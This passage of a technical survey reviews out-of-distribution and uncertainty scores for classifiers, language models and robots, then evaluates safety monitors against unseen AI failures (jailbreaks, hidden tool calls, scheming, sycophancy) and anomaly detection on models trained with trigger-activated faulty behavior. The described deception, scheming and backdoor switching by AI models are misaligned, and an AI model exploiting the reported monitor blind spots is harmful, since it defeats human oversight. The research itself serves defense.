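The left side adds the quantities from the two separate rules. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and e is 0.5. An input with p = 0.85 and a density ratio of 0.1 scores 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.115, so the rule rejects it, although neither term alone would reach 0.1. The combined rule can therefore reject an input that is somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unusual, which two separate thresholds might both accept.

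Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that the ideal score is still such a sum when the designer instead fixes the share of ID inputs that the system must accept. They also prove that no method can learn a nearly ideal detector from ID data alone if the method has to work for every possible OOD distribution, again because the OOD density is unknown.

To solve this, they collect unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, some ID and some OOD, and train a simple classifier to distinguish these inputs from the training data. The classifier's output estimates the density ratio. They tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean of two rates, the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over all thresholds and five OOD sets.

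| Score | Average rate |
|---|---|
| MSP | 12.7% |
| Density ratio, learned from labelled OOD images | 13.0% |
| MSP plus that density ratio | 6.1% |
| MSP plus ASH | 10.9% |
| MSP plus density ratio, learned from unlabelled images | 5.8% |

The density ratio on its own is no better than the MSP, but their sum halves the rate. Of the existing OOD scores listed, ASH, which alters the activations before computing the energy, combined best with the MSP, but the gain was much smaller. The larger gain depended on having unlabelled images, half of which were OOD and came from the same source as the OOD images in the test. A hospital could collect such data if a new scanner regularly produced unusual images, but not for a fault that has yet to occur.

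Without OOD data, the designer has to combine the MSP with an ordinary OOD score, and a plain sum can let that score interfere with the ranking of familiar images. Xia and Bouganis therefore multiply. With the sign reversed so that a high score means "reject", and with their default settings, their formula is

score(x) = (1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(z − 3))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the image's OOD score exceeds the ID average. That OOD score comes from the activations, using either ViM's residual or the length of the vector. The second factor is 1.05 at z = 0, so the MSP determines the ranking among typical images. The factor rises to 2 at z = 3 and about 21 at z = 6. An image with an MSP of 0.9 has a combined score of 0.105 at z = 0 and 2.1 at z = 6. But an image with an MSP of 0.9999 has a combined score of only 0.002 at z = 6, so a strange image can still score low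 if the classifier is extremely confident about it.

This formula matched or beat the MSP in their tests on convolutional networks. It did slightly worse in later tests on a vision transformer in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026).

That paper proposes keeping the two scores separate, so that an image must pass one threshold on the MSP and another on an OOD score. AURC then counts accepted OOD images as errors too, and at each share of accepted ID images it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate. The table gives AURCs in percent for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet vision transformer, for each score alone and then together with the MSP. The values depend on how many OOD images a set contains, so only values in the same column are comparable.

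| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Energy | 20.6 → 19.8 | 34.6 → 34.2 | 35.6 → 24.1 | 21.4 → 9.8 |
| Nearest neighbor | 22.1 → 19.7 | 34.7 → 33.5 | 26.1 → 22.9 | 10.3 → 7.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 34.0 → 20.2 | 46.5 → 35.5 | 25.2 → 22.6 | 9.9 → 7.7 |
| ViM | 27.1 → 19.8 | 35.9 → 32.1 | 30.0 → 23.2 | 14.0 → 8.2 |

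On ImageNet, none of these OOD scores beats the MSP on its own, but combining the Mahalanobis score with the MSP clearly improves on the MSP alone. Adding the Mahalanobis score lowers the AURC by about a fifth for far-OOD images and by about 6% for near-OOD ones. Adding the energy score instead barely helps, perhaps because it comes from the same logits as the MSP.

Part of this improvement comes from how it is measured. If one threshold is set so low that every image passes, only the other score matters, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than either score alone. The evaluation also uses the test labels, which no designer has, to choose the best pair.

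Li and colleagues therefore ran one test with thresholds chosen in advance, using CIFAR-100 images as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They then applied these thresholds to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits from MNIST. They measured F1, which is high only if most accepted images are ID and correctly classified, and most ID images are among them. F1 was 24.4% with the MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. With thresholds chosen on the test images themselves, both together would have reached 31.9%. Adding a second score therefore raised F1 by 1.1 to 1.6 points, while using thresholds chosen for a different kind of OOD image lowered it by 5.9 points.

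The paper also reports that OOD scores work badly as the error score, but this experiment is less convincing. The near-OOD AURC on CIFAR-100 is 19.8% with the MSP as the error score and ViM as the OOD score, and 67.3% with the two exchanged. But an image has to pass both thresholds in either case, so exchanging the scores can't change which images the system is able to accept. The difference probably comes from a mistake in the calculation, such as a reversed sign. The comparisons by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence that OOD scores rank errors poorly.

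The best score to combine with the MSP also depends on the network. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 on ImageNet, ReAct worked better with the MSP than the Mahalanobis score did. Adding ReAct lowered the AURC from 16.8% to 14.6% on near-OOD images and from 4.8% to 3.9% on far-OOD ones. A training method that combines altered images, flat minima and averaged weights lowered the AURC of the MSP alone to 15.6% and 3.8%. On far-OOD images, this training helped about as much as adding ReAct, and using both lowered the AURC to 3.2%.

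## Do the scores predict bad output from language models and robots?

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a summary can be partly right, and a robot can perform well for a minute and then drop an object. Selective generation extends the rejection of doubtful classifications to such outputs. The system scores each output and withholds those that are probably bad. The score therefore has to rank outputs by quality, and an output can be good even if its input was unfamiliar.

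### Summaries and translations in 2022

Ren and colleagues tested whether the scores predict bad output from the summarizer and translator for which they had built their relative Mahalanobis detector. People rated summaries of 100 texts from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5, and a separate model called BLEURT graded the translations. The results are now mainly of historical interest because each system did only one narrow task.

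They compared scores with quality using Kendall's τ, which is the share of output pairs that a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. For perplexity, τ was 0.256 on BBC articles, the in-domain data, and 0.068 on chat dialogues. Ignoring ties, perplexity ranked about 63% of pairs correctly on the articles and about 53% on the dialogues.

| Score | BBC summaries | All summaries | In-domain translations | All translations |
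|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Across all four collections taken together, summaries got worse as the distance rose, but among BBC articles alone, distance had almost no relation to quality. Distance seems to have worked mainly by separating collections that the summarizer handled well from those it handled badly, while perplexity helped to rank outputs within a familiar collection. Ren and colleagues similarly explain the gain from combining them by saying that perplexity reflects ambiguity in the data and distance reflects a lack of training data.

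The combined score is the sum of an output's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 50th, which gets 110. Adding the ranks requires no quality grades, and it worked about as well as a linear regression trained on grades for a tenth of the data.

The model produced good translations of the legal texts that the detector had failed to flag as OOD. Using the combined score to decide which translations to withhold left these texts until last, along with the in-domain texts, so the failure to detect their source still correctly predicted translation quality.

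### Plain distance on general-purpose models

The results were much worse for larger models that do many tasks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, translation and summarization. For scores that need a reference set, it used 1,000 training examples per task.

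Their measure is the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). The system withholds outputs one by one, starting with the highest score, and the average quality of the remaining outputs is then averaged over all stopping points. The PRR is the score's improvement over random withholding, divided by a perfect ranking's improvement. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. Withholding it first gives average qualities of 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 after zero, one, two and three answers are withheld, or 0.94 overall, while random withholding gives 0.75. A score that withholds a correct answer first and the wrong one second gets 0.85, so its PRR is about 0.56. A negative PRR means that the score does worse than random withholding.

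The table gives PRRs by output length in characters, over all tasks and both models. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the output.

| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| Mahalanobis with token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
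| Agreement between several sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Withholding outputs by Mahalanobis distance was usually worse than withholding them at random. The combined score did well on question answering and was the best score for Stable LM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it was worse than sequence probability alone in every length band, including the three not shown. Adding a distance can therefore make a good score worse if the distance is only weakly related to output quality.

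*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 scores predict hallucinations, which are statements that lack support in the supplied text or in what the model should have learned. The tests covered four tasks with three models, for 12 combinations. The plain and relative Mahalanobis scores were each among the five worst in 10 of the 12. Each was therefore among the five worst for at least one model on every task, even the one that asks about things that do not exist.

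Agnimo and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that the same model writes both the true and the false answers, so a false answer need not have unusual activations. They tested two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are several generations old. The scores may rank differently on current models, but the explanation does not depend on model size.

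Length was again a confounder. When the larger Llama model answered from supplied documents, 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores. Among responses of similar length, it did little better than chance.

### Measuring every token

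The distances in both studies start from one averaged activation vector per response. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure each token separately and use a reference set of correct answers:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and grade its answers against the known ones.
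2. Keep the answers that pass. At every layer, fit one Gaussian to the activation vectors of all their tokens.
3. For a new response, compute every token's squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce the list of layer scores to its 10 main principal components, and add the sequence probability.
5. Use a linear regression to turn these numbers into a prediction of quality.

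The method trains the regression on graded answers held back from step 2, because vectors used to fit a Gaussian tend to lie closer to it than new vectors do. It then refits the Gaussians on all the training data. A relative version also subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian.

Averaging the distances instead of the vectors also keeps the tokens' spread around their own average, which an averaged vector loses.

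In tests on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, distances from averaged vectors had PRRs close to or below zero on nearly every dataset. Token distances did better on all but one dataset, usually at middle layers. The table gives PRRs for Llama, using the relative version of the trained distance. The last column shows SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a small neural network directly on the activations.

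| Task | Sequence probability | Trained distance | Both | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| SAMSum, dialogue summaries | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
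| SciQ, science questions | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The combination beats sequence probability on six of these nine tasks. The gain on MMLU is very large, but adding distance barely helps on trivia, where the model's probabilities already work well. The method adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that compare several sampled answers add at least 315%.

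The same approach can check individual claims within a long text. With Mistral 7B, the trained distance detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the claim's tokens. Another probability score, which considers only alternative wordings that would change the claim's meaning, reached 0.72, and adding the distance raised this to 0.75.

### How much of the gain comes from labels?

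This method uses graded answers twice, to filter bad answers out of the reference set and to train the regression. Without the filter, the reference set represents the model's usual output, including its errors, and the token distances did consistently worse. Filtering raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, that gain is about as large as the trained distance's total PRR.

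The regression seems to contribute less on a familiar task. It often matched or beat the distance at the best single layer, so its main benefit may be that nobody has to find that layer. A few hundred graded answers were nearly enough on most datasets.

The regression can hurt performance on a new task. Vazhentsev and colleagues held out one dataset, trained the regression on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset. The table gives PRRs for Llama.

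| Task | Sequence probability | Both, trained on this task | Both, trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| SAMSum | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

On the last two tasks, sequence probability alone would have worked better. SAPLMA did even worse, falling from 0.39 to 0.09 on SciQ. A more cautious combination, which uses the ranks of the two scores, stayed close to sequence probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA and still reached 0.77 on MMLU. The full regression is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, which is a weakness in a method derived from OOD detection, so the rank-based combination is probably the better choice when the questions may change.

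### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model's last layer works like an image classifier's, except that its classes are tokens. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to adapt two detectors from image classification. Both detectors compare the penultimate activation vector z with the last layer's weights.

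The first, NCI, measures how closely z points in the direction of the top token's weight vector w:

NCI(z) = wᵀ(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

where μ is the mean of the training activations. The second, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token overtook the top one. For a rival token c with logit f_c and weight vector w_c, the distance is

(f_top − f_c) / ‖w − w_c‖

The detector divides this by ‖z − μ‖ and averages over alternative tokens. Both numbers are high when the model is confident, so their negatives serve as OOD scores.

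The adaptation required three changes. First, μ is hard to compute for a language model's vast training data, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across tokens. This point is the origin when the last layer has no bias terms, as in their Llama model. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, the substitute gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a mean computed from the task's training questions.

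Second, a vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant at any given step. Averaging fDBD over only the 1,000 most likely alternatives raised the AUROC on CSQA from 0.68 to 0.69. Third, a response has many tokens, so the detector averages its score over all of them. This also worked when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, although the sampled token was not always the most likely one.

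With μ at the origin and no bias terms, NCI is the top logit divided by the length of z. Suppose z = (3, 4), the top token's weights are (1, 1) and the only other token's are (1, 0). The logits are 7 and 3, so NCI is 7/5 = 1.4, and fDBD is 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling z raises the top token's probability from 98.2% to 99.97%, but both scores stay the same. They therefore correct for vector length, as Mahalanobis++ does, but they no longer compare the input with any reference set. In this form they measure how decisively the model chooses a token, so an unfamiliar input lowers them only if it makes the model less decisive.

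The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, which Liu and colleagues treat as hallucinations. AQuA contains algebra problems. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. SelfCheckGPT checks sampled answers for contradictions.

| Score | Llama 3B, CSQA | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3B, AQuA | Qwen 7B, CSQA | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
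| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD, best number of rivals | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The geometric scores beat perplexity throughout, with almost no extra computation. fDBD leads the best competing method in each column by 1 to 5 percentage points, counting several methods not shown. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so differences of a few points on it could be due to chance.

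Comparing sampled answers works less well here than on short factual questions, perhaps because two correct solutions can look very different. Liu and colleagues also used only three samples, which may have weakened the results of those methods. On TriviaQA, where answers are often just a few tokens long, the geometric scores can lose their advantage.

### When a familiar question gets a false answer

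Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The question and answer are both ordinary text, so a score that measures distance from ordinary text should be low. The model's probabilities may reveal the error if "Canberra" was almost as likely. But if the model learned the mistake from its training data, it may give "Sydney" a high probability, and then neither score will catch the error.

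TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such misconceptions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 on this dataset and NCI had 0.68. Both scores are better than guessing, but a user who relied on them would still accept many false answers.

Distance helps more when some inputs come from tasks the model does badly. In the 2022 experiment, adding output distance to perplexity helped across all summaries but not on BBC articles alone. On a single familiar task, the evidence favours distance only when the reference set consists of answers known to be good. Even then, the gain depends on the task, so someone has to grade a sample of answers to find out whether distance is worth adding.

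### Detecting failed robot runs

A robot's mistakes can be easier to detect, because they may take it into situations that no demonstration contains. *VLA-FAIL* monitors two models, X-VLA and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short plan of movements. Each token stands for one movement in the plan, and the distance score is the largest distance among the tokens.

These models start each plan from random noise, which would add variation unrelated to what the robot sees, so the detector computes its activations from the same fixed noise every time. With X-VLA on a kitchen task, fitting a separate Gaussian at each token position raised the average precision for detecting failures from 0.67 to 1.00.

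A second check compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. Persistent disagreement suggests the robot is acting erratically. The full system raises an alarm if either check crosses its threshold. The thresholds are set using 20 successful runs, with a target of at most 5% false alarms.

The table gives the share of failed runs caught, then the share of successful runs wrongly flagged. It leaves out a sixth task, for which the paper prints identical figures for both models.

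| Task | X-VLA, distance | X-VLA, both checks | π0.5, distance | π0.5, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 7% / 0% | 52% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer | 96% / 7% | 96% / 7% | 61% / 12% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% / 7% | 100% / 14% | 1% / 5% | 89% / 12% |
| Stack T | 87% / 0% | 89% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer | 89% / 17% | 92% / 17% | 24% / 0% | 33% / 0% |

The distance works much better on X-VLA than on π0.5. Some of the poor results may come from the threshold, because one odd run among the 20 can set it far too high. On Blocks, for example, the distance had an average precision of 0.83 for X-VLA and 0.73 for π0.5, so it ranked runs better than you would expect from the catch rates.

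The false alarm rates are also uncertain. Each model made roughly 80 runs per task, and of the X-VLA runs left for testing, only about 2% succeeded on Stack T and 11% on Mixer. The 17% false alarm rate on Mixer is probably one false alarm in six successful runs, and the 0% rate on Stack T may come from a single successful run.

The difference between the models persists in Libero-Plus, a much larger set of simulated tasks. The distance check detected every failure of X-VLA in all four groups of tasks, with false alarm rates of about 1% to 7%. For π0.5 it detected only 20% to 44% of failures, with false alarm rates of 4% to 6%. Using both checks on π0.5 raised the detection rate to 78–94%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 7–14%.

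The two checks tend to catch different failures. The distance is better at catching a robot that repeats a movement in an endless loop or falls back on a default action that doesn't fit the scene, and it often detects failures earlier. The consistency check is better at catching rapid, jerky movements. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops before the task is done or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction. Catching those failures requires checking the task itself, for example with a separate vision-language model that compares the camera images with the instruction.

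## Do the scores catch harmful changes in a model's behavior?

A language model can write fluent, competent text while deceiving its user. Developers therefore often run a monitor, such as a second model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The classifier's training data can cover only the kinds of misbehavior that someone anticipated, and an OOD score might help catch the rest.

This is hard to test with existing safety classifiers because their training data already covers most of the failures a researcher could think of. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on data that left out certain failures, then tested them on those failures. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

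### Seven kinds of unseen failure

The training set contains about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations. A language model wrote the responses with a set level of harmful intent, and another model graded the harm. The seven test sets cover other kinds of failure:

- **Jailbreaks:** the prompt disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a tool exists, or that a failed call succeeded.
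- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant uses a tool without telling the user. In one case, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails out the user's profile before answering.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's private reasoning contains a plan to do harm without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user whatever they say, even a user who mentions 13 murders.
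- **Controlling advice:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices.

The monitor adds the classifier's score to an OOD score multiplied by a constant λ. The Mahalanobis version of the OOD score measures how far the classifier's last-layer activations at the last token are from those of safe training conversations. To choose λ without using any unseen failures, Feng and colleagues took the largest value that did not reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations flagged) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

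The table gives recall in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Classifier alone | with perplexity | with Mahalanobis | with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
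| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, average recall is 31.3% for the classifier, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis score and 39.2% with both OOD scores.

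Recall on the two tool sets and on insecure code stays below 10% in every column. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1%, so the classifier alone does worse than chance on missing tools and insecure code. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score raises average recall but loses most of the small gains on these three sets. A model prompted to rate conversations against written rules caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls but did much worse than the classifier overall.

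The Mahalanobis score raised average recall on the unseen failures by 3 to 9 percentage points for all six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. In the Qwen2.5 family, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both OOD scores, slightly outperformed a classifier about 20 times larger alone. But in the Gemma 2 family, the largest classifier alone beat the smallest one combined with both scores.

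The gain from adding the Mahalanobis score to the classifier depends on the threshold. When the monitor may flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the score raises the eight-set average from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raises the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. The classifier alone at 2% does almost as well as the classifier with the Mahalanobis score at 1%.

The gain also depends on which activations the detector uses. With activations from the model before safety training, or averaged over tokens, the eight-set average was between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the classifier's 38.8%. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the unseen failures themselves, so the 44.8% may be slightly too high. Still, it makes sense to prefer the last token, because the classifier makes its decision there.

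### Which failures stand out?

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen classifier along the main principal components to explain these differences. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling responses also fell near this line, so their distances were fairly ordinary. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away, where the Mahalanobis score gave the largest relative gains.

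Those relative gains start from a recall near zero. On this classifier, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% for missing tools. The absolute gains were much larger for jailbreaks (32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (24.8% to 43.4%). The plot may explain why the distance responds to insecure code at all, but not why the monitor still misses about 97% of it.

Adding the two scores may be part of the reason. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A distance of 90 then adds 9 to the classifier's score. If the classifier gives the conversation −3, the total is 6 and the monitor flags it. If the classifier is confident that the conversation is safe and gives it −7, the total is 2 and the monitor lets it pass. A separate threshold for the distance would avoid this, but false alarms from both thresholds would then count toward the 1% limit.

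Some of what is new about an input may also be missing from the activations, because a network can drop distinctions that its training didn't require. Perplexity misses lies about tools because it is averaged over the conversation, which dilutes the effect of the few unusual tokens.

Training on more kinds of failure helped more than adding both OOD scores. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B classifier on the original data plus six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. Recall averaged 51.8% across the seven possible splits, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both OOD scores. It reached 40.7% on hidden tool calls and 30.7% on missing tools, partly because training on either of these sets helps the classifier detect the other. Recall on insecure code, which resembles none of the other sets, stayed at 1.9%.

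### Harmless novelty

An OOD score doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar inputs from harmless ones. To measure the resulting false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The table shows the share of these conversations that each monitor flagged, alongside its average recall over the eight unsafe sets.

| Monitor | Unsafe conversations flagged | Harmless Swahili flagged |
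|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| with Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With the Mahalanobis score, the monitor was more than twice as likely to flag a harmless conversation in Swahili as it was to flag an unsafe one. Perplexity gave most of the gain in recall with far fewer of these false alarms.

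Adding examples to the reference set is an easy fix once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. But another unfamiliar language or a new product feature could cause the same problem, and the test does not show whether the corrected monitor would still catch misbehavior in Swahili.

### Models trained to switch behavior

The failures in MOOD are mostly visible in the conversation text. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the text looks normal. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a system that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The predicted pictures could be the same whether the diamond stays in place or someone tampers with the cameras.

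Models that naturally change their behavior in harmful ways are hard to find, so researchers train models to switch between two ways of answering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained eight language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For addition, the faulty rule accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. Asked about 23 + 45, the model should accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob.

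The detector used only Alice's easy questions as its reference set:

1. At every layer, train a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the activations.
2. For each question, collect the outputs of these classifiers in a list, with one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the lists and use the Mahalanobis distance as the score.

The lists are far shorter than the activation vectors, so their covariance is much easier to estimate. The score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly on most question sets where the model had clearly learned both behaviors.

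A high AUROC here doesn't guarantee a usable detector, because the threshold has to be set on easy questions. Suppose scores average 5 on Alice's easy questions, 9 on Alice's hard ones and 13 on Bob's hard ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC on hard questions is nearly 1. But a threshold that accepts 95% of the easy questions would be about 6.6, so the detector would flag almost every hard question, including those the model answers truthfully. The paper acknowledges this difficulty.

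The detector could also succeed just by recognizing the name. When EleutherAI, which made these models, switched to two varied groups of names in its *MAD research update*, the original detector did significantly worse, even though the name should be little help to a classifier trained to predict the answer.

### Where the distance worked

EleutherAI then tried scoring the activations directly. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of the scores computed for one input at a time, with an average AUROC of 0.87. It did poorly on three question sets, but its AUROC was at least 0.988 on the rest.

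Johnston and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table gives the AUROC of the single-layer Mahalanobis distance, averaged over layers.

| Questions | Faulty rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit one too high | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | First digit one too high | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | First digit one too high | 0.857 | 0.936 |
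| Does a city's population exceed a given size? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it in the eastern hemisphere? | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| Is a review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.549 | 0.525 |
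| Is a science answer correct? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | 0.464 | 0.419 |

Combining the layers raised Llama's AUROC to 1.000 on all three arithmetic tasks but left its other results near or below chance. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so there was little to detect in those tasks. In the science set, over 99% of the easy answers were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so even normal test questions differed sharply from the reference set. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and reviews, and the detector still missed the change.

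More elaborate detectors didn't solve this. Johnston and colleagues tried a score that counts internal features never active on the reference set, but it correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. They also tried estimates of how much each part of the network affected the final answer. These estimates were more independent of the activations, and with Mistral they raised the AUROC on sentence pairs to 0.957. On Llama, however, they did worse on average than the plain activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of its new methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

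The best predictor of success was how far apart the two behaviors lay in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (total variance of the activations)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activation vectors for the two groups of names. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral.

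A simplified calculation gives a similar range. Both models have 4,096 activations per layer. Suppose each activation has a variance of 1 and the two groups differ only in their means. At S = 0.01, the means are 6.4 units apart, so a linear classifier trained on labelled examples can separate the groups almost perfectly. But the shift adds only 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the distance has an AUROC of only about 0.6. At S = 0.1, the shift adds 410 and the AUROC is close to 1.

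Larger changes in behavior are not always easier to detect. Detection was poor on reviews despite a large change, but it worked well for modular addition on Mistral, where the names had little effect on the answers.

The distance was also slightly worse at detecting Bob's behavior on questions where the faulty rule gives a wrong answer. The AUROC on those questions was 0.790 for Mistral and 0.712 for Llama, compared with 0.828 and 0.750 where the rule gives the correct answer. The score seems to respond to the switch itself and not to its harmful result, so someone reviewing the flagged answers would find many correct ones.

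The fixed-marker test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, where a marker in the prompt triggers a hostile response, gave similar results on Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma model. As the number of training examples increased from 1,024 to 4,096, the share of prompts on which the marker worked rose from 48% to 99%, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.973.

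### Scoring a whole batch

Detection improves if the detector can use a batch of unlabelled test inputs as well as the trusted ones. One such score gives more weight to deviations along directions in which the batch varies more than the reference set. It raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Combining the layers gave an AUROC of 0.975 on Mistral's reviews.

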